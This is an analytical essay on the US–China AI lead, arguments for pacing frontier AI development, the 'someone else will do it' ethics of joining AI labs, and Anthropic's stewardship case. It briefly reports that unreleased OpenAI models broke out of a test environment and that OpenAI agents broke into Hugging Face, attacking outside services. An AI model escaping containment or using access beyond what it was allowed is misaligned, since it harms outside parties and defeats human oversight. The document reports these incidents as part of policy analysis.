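Chinese models appear further behind American ones on tests whose questions are secret. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that they were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers, perhaps unintentionally, "teach to the test". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to current American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But Tveit Ihle independently found a similar gap, which is a reason to trust the longer estimates more than the shorter ones.

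Release dates may also understate the American lead. American developers often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", which seems to contradict the findings above. But the 2.7% gap it reported is a difference in scores, which doesn't convert neatly into time. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on an average of tests, yet a Western model had reached GLM-5.2's level only four months earlier.

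A government deciding whether to slow down also needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted that before the end of 2026 China would match Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic built earlier that year. An American think tank predicted February 2027.

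### Why the compute ratios differ

Estimates of America's advantage in computing power vary more than estimates of its lead. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, ChinaTalk puts it at sixteen to one, and 80,000 Hours gives both sixteen to one and fifty to one.

Wang compares the two countries' capacity. ChinaTalk's ratio of sixteen to one, which comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compares what the top American developers can use with what Chinese developers can use, including chips they rent abroad. This ratio could be higher than Wang's because America's compute is more concentrated in its leading AI companies, though Wang doesn't say what he includes. 80,000 Hours presents sixteen to one as a ratio between countries, which makes the two figures look more contradictory than they are.

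The United States produces fifty times as much computing power as China. China uses far more than it makes, because its companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

The choice of ratio matters because IFP uses it to estimate how much China gains by copying. IFP calculates from past trends that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about seven months, leaving about six that copying would have to explain. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. A sevenfold advantage would then produce a lead of only about nine months, leaving two for copying to explain. The sixteenfold figure is better here because developers train models with the chips they can use, not with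 their country's total. Still, the estimate is fragile, since an ordinary disagreement about what to count can change it by a factor of three.

### What would happen if American developers slowed down

A common view is that if America slowed down, China would continue at the same speed and eventually overtake it. In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis that disputes this. It starts from the figures above: Chinese models are about six to seven months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. (The headline figures leave out the two months it adds for unreleased models.)

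ChinaTalk calls the way Chinese AI developers follow American ones "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers also wait for American ones to prove which techniques work, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price. Some of the advantage also comes from espionage and from reading blog posts.

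In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, American companies face limits on what they may use to build AI, such as compute or automated AI research. ChinaTalk expects America to lose a sizable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company can give up a lot of compute and lose little time. By IFP's figures, halving American compute would set American companies back about three months. Chinese developers wouldn't slow down at once, because they would still have months of released American work to learn from, but they would have less left to copy as they got closer.

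In the other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model for longer before release. Suppose they currently release models as soon as they finish them, and Chinese developers match each one seven months later. The American companies then start holding every model for six months of tests. If Chinese developers don't need American models, they publish their equivalent one month after the American release. If the wait for American releases delays their own work by six months, the gap between released models stays at seven months.

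| | Lead among released models | Lead including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| No American delay | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, China on schedule | 1 month | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, China slips three months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Six-month delay, China slips six months | 7 months | 13 months |

None of these delays reduces the lead in what each country has built. The middle column is relevant to a company worried about losing customers, and the last to a government worried about a decisive strategic advantage. In practice, delays would also cost American companies revenue that they could have spent on chips, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

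As ChinaTalk points out, delaying the release of models isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. This limits how much a delay can improve safety. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, as IFP describes in its report on automated AI research. A longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack.

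### How much China depends on American models

ChinaTalk's analysis depends on how much drafting helps, which nobody has measured directly. Distillation can teach a small model a great deal. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its most powerful model to raise a small one's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Catching up with the best models is harder and needs much more data.

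Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks people exaggerate China's dependence on distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* says that developers distil because it is cheaper and less annoying than hiring human experts, and that China has plenty of experts. Distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines what Anthropic disclosed about Chinese use of Claude and concludes that the effects were very mixed.

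Events in autumn 2026 gave some evidence on the other side. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to distil, and Anthropic claimed that its measures cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. In November people familiar with Zhipu said that these safeguards had helped delay its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, another Chinese developer. On 19 November a new American rule restricted the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that compute entirely.

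These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, so it would still have models to learn from if only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down.

In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff not to distil other companies' models, because copying could help ByteDance catch up but would make it hard to overtake them. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. His decision suggests that distillation is useful now, but that a Chinese company with enough money can plan to do without it.

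If the United States cut off distillation and then slowed down, Chinese developers would fall further behind at first, but those who learned to manage without American models would have no reason to slow down too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also notes that a company that learns from a rival's discoveries avoids much of the cost of research, which makes it easier to overtake that rival.

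### Whether every month counts

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His estimate is close to other estimates, but he also assumes that a month's delay would shorten the lead by about a month, and that a month of lead is worth more than whatever the delay would achieve. ChinaTalk challenges only the first assumption.

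The British figures support Sacks's view, since they suggest that the gap narrowed in 2026 even though American developers were not pausing. After Kimi K3 topped a widely watched coding leaderboard in July, he warned against slowing American development with excessive regulation. 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which seems inconsistent with his concern about a lead of only months. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. His estimate of the lead might be right even if his positions are inconsistent.

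People who want the United States to have a longer lead before it slows down should be able to say how long a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Amodei has argued that the United States can slow down only by as much as it leads, so a larger lead should make people more willing to slow down. Qian doubts it will, because people keep finding new reasons to think China is about to catch up.

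Qian calls these reasons the "but China" bundle. Some concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and others concern its results (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). A person who accepts that America has the best models can still point to one of these and argue that America must not lose its only advantage.

Qian tries to show that the items matter less than they seem to:

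- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and what Chinese developers lack is advanced chips.
- **Data.** Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, so both countries' developers start from largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress also depends increasingly on specialised data for later training, an industry in which China is behind.

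The talent figures cover only researchers who had already moved to America, so they are compatible with 80,000 Hours' report that more and more of the leading researchers who studied in China are staying there. Electricity might also matter more over a longer period than the one Qian has in mind. Wang thinks China would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip shortage. But he has become more doubtful of its chances over the past year, because the compute gap is widening and Chinese chips are at least a decade from competing with the best American ones.

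Anthropic argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and Aschenbrenner had a two-year lead in mind. If Qian is right, once the lead reaches 12 months, many of the people who now ask for that much will want 24. This prediction about American psychology could be wrong.

### Secret programmes, intentions and the value of a lead

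All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes a "black box" scenario in which Chinese developers and ministries keep a powerful model to themselves and the world hears only rumours. Epoch AI's method would then show the American lead growing while it was actually shrinking. A secret project would still need many chips, but smuggling and renting chips abroad make those hard to count too.

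Public statements are a poor guide to intentions. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Two months later the state newspaper *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal for pacing a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer reconciles these statements by saying that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A government with that view might restrain its developers for its own reasons and still refuse to do so at America's request. It might also change its mind if AI research became largely automated.

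Test scores also don't measure how much a lead matters. If America stopped development for six months and China continued at full speed, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month. That margin would terrify someone who holds the dominance doctrine, but it would matter little to someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did.

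## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Arguments about what China would do if America slowed down assume that American developers' decisions matter. Many people doubt even that, usually saying "If we don't do it, someone else will." Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) point out in *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* that supporters and critics of AI both call it unstoppable, and that the "someone else" is often an enemy nation.

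A person who says this may mean any of three things:

1. Technology follows its own course, so AGI will come whatever people decide.
2. Any one researcher or company is replaceable.
3. Rivals cannot coordinate, so they can't all stop even if they all want to.

Historians can test whether technology's course is inevitable by looking for societies that turned down something useful. Evidence on whether a particular person or company is replaceable has to come from hiring and from what happened when someone refused a job or a contract. Whether rivals can coordinate depends on treaties, inspections and the payoffs in game-theoretic models of racing.

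Whaling shows that collective action can curb an industry even when each person in it is replaceable. A whaler who quit in 1980 would have changed very little, because someone else would have taken his place on the ship. But in 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, and the industry shrank to a few countries. Conversely, a single company can be hard to replace even if AI developers never reach an agreement. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and nobody could quickly take its place.

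If the claim about technology were true in its most extreme form, the other two would follow, because nothing anyone did would matter. Few people go that far. People usually mean that someone will build AGI eventually, which leaves open whether it comes in 2028 or 2048, who builds it and how well they test it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) suspects that people overlook this and assume that if nobody can stall AI forever, any delay is worth nothing.

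### George the chemist

Is it all right to take a job just because someone else would do it anyway? The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to support the family, which strains them all. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says no because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job will otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would advance the research faster. He admits that this man's zeal is part of the reason he wants George.

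A utilitarian, who judges an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought that each person is specially responsible for what they do themselves, whereas a utilitarian holds George just as responsible for what the other chemist does if George refuses. He also said that a utilitarian attacks George's integrity by expecting him to set aside a conviction at the centre of his life because of somebody else's plans.

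The obvious reply is that if the zealot develops a worse nerve agent, George's integrity does nothing for the people the agent kills.

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter, and he thought they needed different answers. To show what is wrong with the second, he imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl and plainly harms someone. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable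 one.

Glover's example of the bandits and the beans doesn't settle how to judge someone who would be replaced if they refused to take part. If a spare bandit were ready to replace anyone who dropped out, the villagers' lunch would be stolen whether or not a particular bandit took part. Glover leaned towards judging acts by their consequences, and he accepted that "someone else will" is sometimes a good argument, if the person using it has counted side effects such as the example a refusal sets.

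Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which "someone else will do it anyway" is clearly a good argument. Four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A rescuer could be the fourth, or could let another volunteer take that place and go elsewhere to save ten other people alone. The rescuer should go elsewhere, because 110 people would then live instead of 100. But Parfit also imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

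The older chemist's reasoning also causes trouble when everyone follows it. Suppose ten chemists are qualified for the job and all ten dislike weapons. Each expects one of the others to accept, so whoever gets the first offer takes it, and the laboratory easily fills the post. Each is replaceable only because the others reason the same way, and if they talked to one another they could agree to leave the post empty. This objection doesn't apply to George's own case, though, because his rival wants the job and talking to him probably wouldn't help.

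### Deciding whether to join a frontier developer

A researcher with an offer from a frontier developer is in something like George's position, but replacement is rarely as complete as it is in his story. In the simplest supply-and-demand model, when one worker withdraws, pay rises a little. The higher pay tempts some people into the field and leads employers to hire fewer. Total employment falls by this fraction of a job:

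*d* / (*d* + *s*)

Here *d* is how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay, and *s* is how strongly the number of willing workers responds to it. If the two are equal, one refusal reduces the number of filled jobs by half a job. If skilled people are scarce and *s* is only a quarter of *d*, the reduction is four-fifths of a job. But a developer that will pay almost anything to fill a post has a *d* close to zero, so refusing its offer does little except raise someone else's salary.

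The older chemist also did not consider that if George takes the job, the zealot may find work at another weapons laboratory. Similarly, if a careful researcher takes a post at one AI developer, the next candidate may go to a rival.

A researcher whose replacement would be equally able does little harm by joining, but also little good. To claim credit for making AI safer without taking blame for speeding it up, researchers have to show that they would do better safety work than whoever would otherwise get the job, and that they would not advance capabilities more than that person would. Some probably can. The stewardship frame rests on a similar claim about whole companies.

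Employees of a large AI company also cannot assume that their individual contributions are too small to matter. Suppose 5,000 employees together add one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per employee if they share responsibility equally, which few people would consider negligible. Equal shares are a crude assumption, since a chief scientist has more influence than a recruiter. Employees could also divide credit for any lives the company saves in the same way.

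Williams's point about integrity applies to only some researchers. Someone who thinks no company should build AGI would be working against their own convictions at a company trying to build it. But a researcher whose main commitment is to making AI safe might feel no such conflict, even at a company they think is taking too much risk.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his choice to leave a charitable funder to help design Claude's character. As an Anthropic employee, he later wrote about holding back AI capabilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In the LessWrong copy of the first essay, he said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all,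 when his work might require him to judge that further training was unsafe.

The same doubt applies to George. The salary is one reason for him to accept the job, but it is also a reason to distrust his thinking, because it would suit him to believe he is replaceable.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing some 300,000 Americans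 a year.

Grace offers her list as informal guesses. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) draws on a larger collection of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many at the time had thought them inevitable. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. Some will probably come off the list. Early electric cars, for instance, may have lost to petrol cars mainly because their batteries were poor. But restraint is also easy to overlook, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records.

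Human cloning is a rather weak precedent for AGI because militaries don't expect it to help them win wars. The hydrogen bomb is a closer one. In 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build it, and some of them hoped to set an example of restraint. President Truman went ahead despite their advice in January 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design in 1955. Some of the best evidence for the view that such weapons were inevitable comes from Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet bomb. He later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, and would have carried on regardless.

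The record on biological weapons is mixed. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Yet the United States did not return to making the weapons, most other countries did not make them either, and the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from cheating.

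Researchers in other fields have paused work and later resumed it, which is closer to what supporters of pacing want. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference the following year they agreed on precautions, and most of the work resumed. Pausing was easier for them than it would be for AI developers, because their field was small and most of its commercial value was still to come. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%.

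These cases show that useful technologies aren't always built as soon as they can be, but they don't rule out the narrower claim that states seldom give up a powerful weapon while they think a rival is building it. AGI may or may not be such a weapon. Grace points out that if building an AI would probably kill its makers, countries might hold back without any treaty once their leaders understood this. But a leader who put the danger at 5% might still go ahead.

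### How talk of a race can start one

Scientists can also keep racing after their rival has dropped out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its effort. He was replaceable, and his colleagues carried on without him even though the race against Germany that had drawn them in was over.

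Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race is under way. Believing they are in a race gives people a reason to neglect safety and regard cooperation as naive, and gives rivals who hear them a reason to start racing too. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), made the general point that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real effects.

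The "missile gap" is a well-known example. In the late 1950s American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, claimed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the next few years anyway, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up. Other factors also drove the build-up, but the false alarm made it easier to justify.

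In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder described how groups that profit from expansion, such as navies and colonial traders, present it to the public as a matter of national security. Leaders come to believe the story or find it too risky to contradict. The country's expansion then frightens other countries into allying against it. German leaders before 1914 complained of an encirclement that their own conduct had done much to cause.

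In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) makes a similar case about AI. Companies direct their warnings of a Chinese victory at the US government, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that the loser will be permanently at the winner's mercy, they will want to catch up or to stop their rival, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Werner describes a loop in which each side's efforts justify the other's. After America restricted chip exports, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry.

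Werner's examples mostly concern what the American government did, so they give little evidence of how much the talk added. DeepSeek's founder seems to have changed course in response to a product, ChatGPT, rather than anything said in a speech. China's government doesn't appear to be racing to AGI even after years of American warnings about a race, so the warnings alone can't have had a very strong effect so far. The talk may have mattered more in Washington, by making the chip restrictions easier to justify.

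### Whether inevitability hides choices

Critics think some people have an interest in making AI look unstoppable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China protects American companies by making any demand for accountability sound like a threat to the nation. People used the argument against a federal data protection law, against antitrust reforms in 2022 and against a bill on AI accountability. More recently, it has helped the industry win investment and subsidies. But AI Now notes that it has also led to export controls, which have caused Nvidia and Oracle to lose customers.

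Tacheva and her co-authors make a broader complaint. They analysed more than 1,200 items, including company statements, policy briefs and media stories, and concluded that this way of talking limits what people can imagine. They would rather ask whether some AI systems should exist at all than how to improve them. Their short conference paper doesn't report how often the argument appears or show whether it changes anyone's mind. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 sets of AI guidelines and found that almost all of them suggested that many of the problems had technical solutions. That is consistent with the complaint, because someone who starts from that assumption will mostly think about how to build AI well rather than whether to build it.

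Defenders of the inevitability frame can answer that they are only being realistic. Even *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, an essay against inevitability, lists the fear that "the other side" will get there first among the pressures to accelerate. A campaigner who ignores that fear may design a ban that only the most cautious countries obey. People can also expect something to happen without approving of it. Health workers who hand out clean needles expect people to inject drugs and want fewer of them to die. A government that expects AGI can likewise work on inspections and emergency plans.

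This defence works for claims about incentives. If someone says "companies will lose money if they stop", a government could change that with a tax or a law, but people who say "nobody can stop this" are telling the government not to bother. Speakers often start with the first claim and end up making the second. Grace thinks people make the same mistake when they argue about China. If only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining its developers, then China could propose that both countries slow down, and someone could tell the Chinese so, though this helps only if the Americans mean what they say.

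### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, people inside the industry published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that accepts much of the argument for replaceability but rejects the conclusion that nobody can do anything. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

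They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

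Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces comments from the statement's website. In one, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at the various companies, in China as well as America, saw that the others wanted to slow down too. The ten reluctant chemists likewise needed to learn that the others were reluctant.

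Some signatories doubted that pacing would work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI.

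Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, objected that the statement was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by saying how much it might improve commutes. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and that fewer people would have signed a stronger statement.

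The signatories also had some power. Several chief scientists and hundreds of senior colleagues would be much harder to replace than one job applicant, and they could have promised to stop work if enough others did the same. Grace had suggested in 2022 that researchers who fear their work could kill everyone might organise to stop doing it. An American walkout wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which is one reason to involve governments, but it might have shown how far the signatories were willing to go.

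Employees had already tried to stop their companies from taking on work that another company had refused. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement it had turned down. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies urged them to resist the military's pressure. Anthropic was in George's position, and OpenAI and Google were in the position of the chemist who would take the job if George refused it.

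Companies may have more room to act alone than the signatories suggested. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic later postponed its next training run, both without waiting for a treaty. But a company might be able to delay training by a few weeks and still be unable to delay it by a year.

In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers themselves to work together. They wrote in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees had instead asked the federal government to help, because companies couldn't coordinate their pace alone.

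## The argument that careful developers should lead

A researcher who joins a frontier developer for the sake of safety is betting that they will do better than whoever would otherwise have got the job. Anthropic's founders made the same bet with a whole company. They left OpenAI and in 2021 started a rival, which now builds some of the world's most capable models. They need three claims to justify this:

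1. The company is safer than whoever would take its place.
2. Being at the frontier lets it improve its rivals' practices and the rules that governments write.
3. It will hold back when the danger is great enough, even at the cost of money or its lead.

A company no safer than its rivals could still do good by winning better rules for everyone, and a careful company that nobody copies could still do good if it built the most dangerous systems itself. But a company that never holds back is careful only when care requires little sacrifice. Even a company that is safer than its rivals, is copied by them, and sometimes holds back could do more harm than good, because one more strong competitor speeds up the race.

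These claims assume that the risk depends on how developers build AI. If superintelligence were equally dangerous whoever built it, putting careful developers in the lead would not reduce the danger. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on which safeguards developers install, how well they can see what happens inside a model, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

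### What the founders promised

OpenAI made a version of the stewardship argument before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

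Most developers that call themselves careful say their caution is a reason for them to lead. OpenAI also said when it would let another developer lead, which is a remarkable promise for a company to make. The weakness is that OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help, and it would make that decision when it had the most to lose.

OpenAI still cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as part of a structure meant to give it good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 the promise was no longer in the company's published principles. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Under the Charter, OpenAI might have responded to the danger of racing by joining forces with a single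 leading project, whereas Altman now wants no single project to have that much power. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic argued that some safety research needs the most capable models, so a company that wants to do the research has to build them. It also reported finishing an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and using it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is some of the best early evidence that it would give up a commercial advantage, though the company was small then and had few customers or investors to disappoint.

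In Anthropic's "Race to the Top", competition for staff and customers spreads good practices to the company's rivals. Amodei says this is not a plan to build safe AI before anyone else builds unsafe AI, and that it works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for leading, since a company in second place would still influence its rivals and would probably speed up the race less.

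### When leaving would be safer

An invented example shows when a careful company does more good than harm by staying in the race. Suppose the chance that advanced AI causes a disaster is 10% if the company stays and 11% if it leaves. Suppose also that leaving would delay frontier AI by two months, and that the other developers would use that time to make their systems safer.

If each month of delay cuts the risk by 0.3 percentage points, leaving brings the risk to 11 − 0.6 = 10.4%, so the company should stay. If each month is worth 0.6 points, leaving brings it to 11 − 1.2 = 9.8%, and the company should go. In general, staying is safer if

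*b* > *m* × *v*,

where *b* is the number of points by which the company's presence lowers the risk, *m* is the number of months by which its departure would delay the frontier, and *v* is the number of points that each month is worth. Here *b* is 1 and *m* is 2, so the company should leave if a month is worth more than half a point.

The one-point benefit could come about as follows. Without the company, every developer's AI would carry an 11% risk. The company has a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system, and its version would carry only an 8.5% risk. Its example also lowers the other developers' risk to 10.5%. The overall risk is then a quarter of 8.5% plus three-quarters of 10.5%, which is 10%. If nobody copied the company, the overall risk would be about 10.4%, and even at 0.3 points a month it would hardly matter whether the company stayed or left. If competition from the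 company instead raised the others' risk to 11.5% by making them careless, the overall risk would be about 10.8%, and leaving would be safer. A company that probably won't build the decisive system therefore does much of its good or harm through its effect on rivals.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but in September Amodei wrote that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If "greatly" means that 18 months would halve an 11% risk, each month of delay would lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, and Anthropic should stay in the race. Someone who accepts that figure but thinks that Anthropic's departure would delay the frontier by four months, or that its presence lowers the risk by only half a point, would reach the opposite conclusion.

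The delay could also be much shorter than two months. If Anthropic closed, many of its researchers and investors would move to OpenAI or Google. The example also assumes that the remaining developers would use the extra months well. Amodei's estimate is for a slowdown in which companies spend the time on alignment.

### Whether rivals follow

Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in written policies. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. These policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

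Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 revision of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy made the company's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate on this, and a written goal gave them a reason to. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. He also thinks the policy may have drawn attention to a few prominent security measures and away from dull but useful ones.

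Recruitment is Amodei's favourite example of the Race to the Top. He says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always become interested in the practice the employees name. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The other companies would then get a false idea of what recruits care about.

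Influence can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worried that when Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, the companies that had copied the policy would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

### The 2026 revision

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as an unconditional promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

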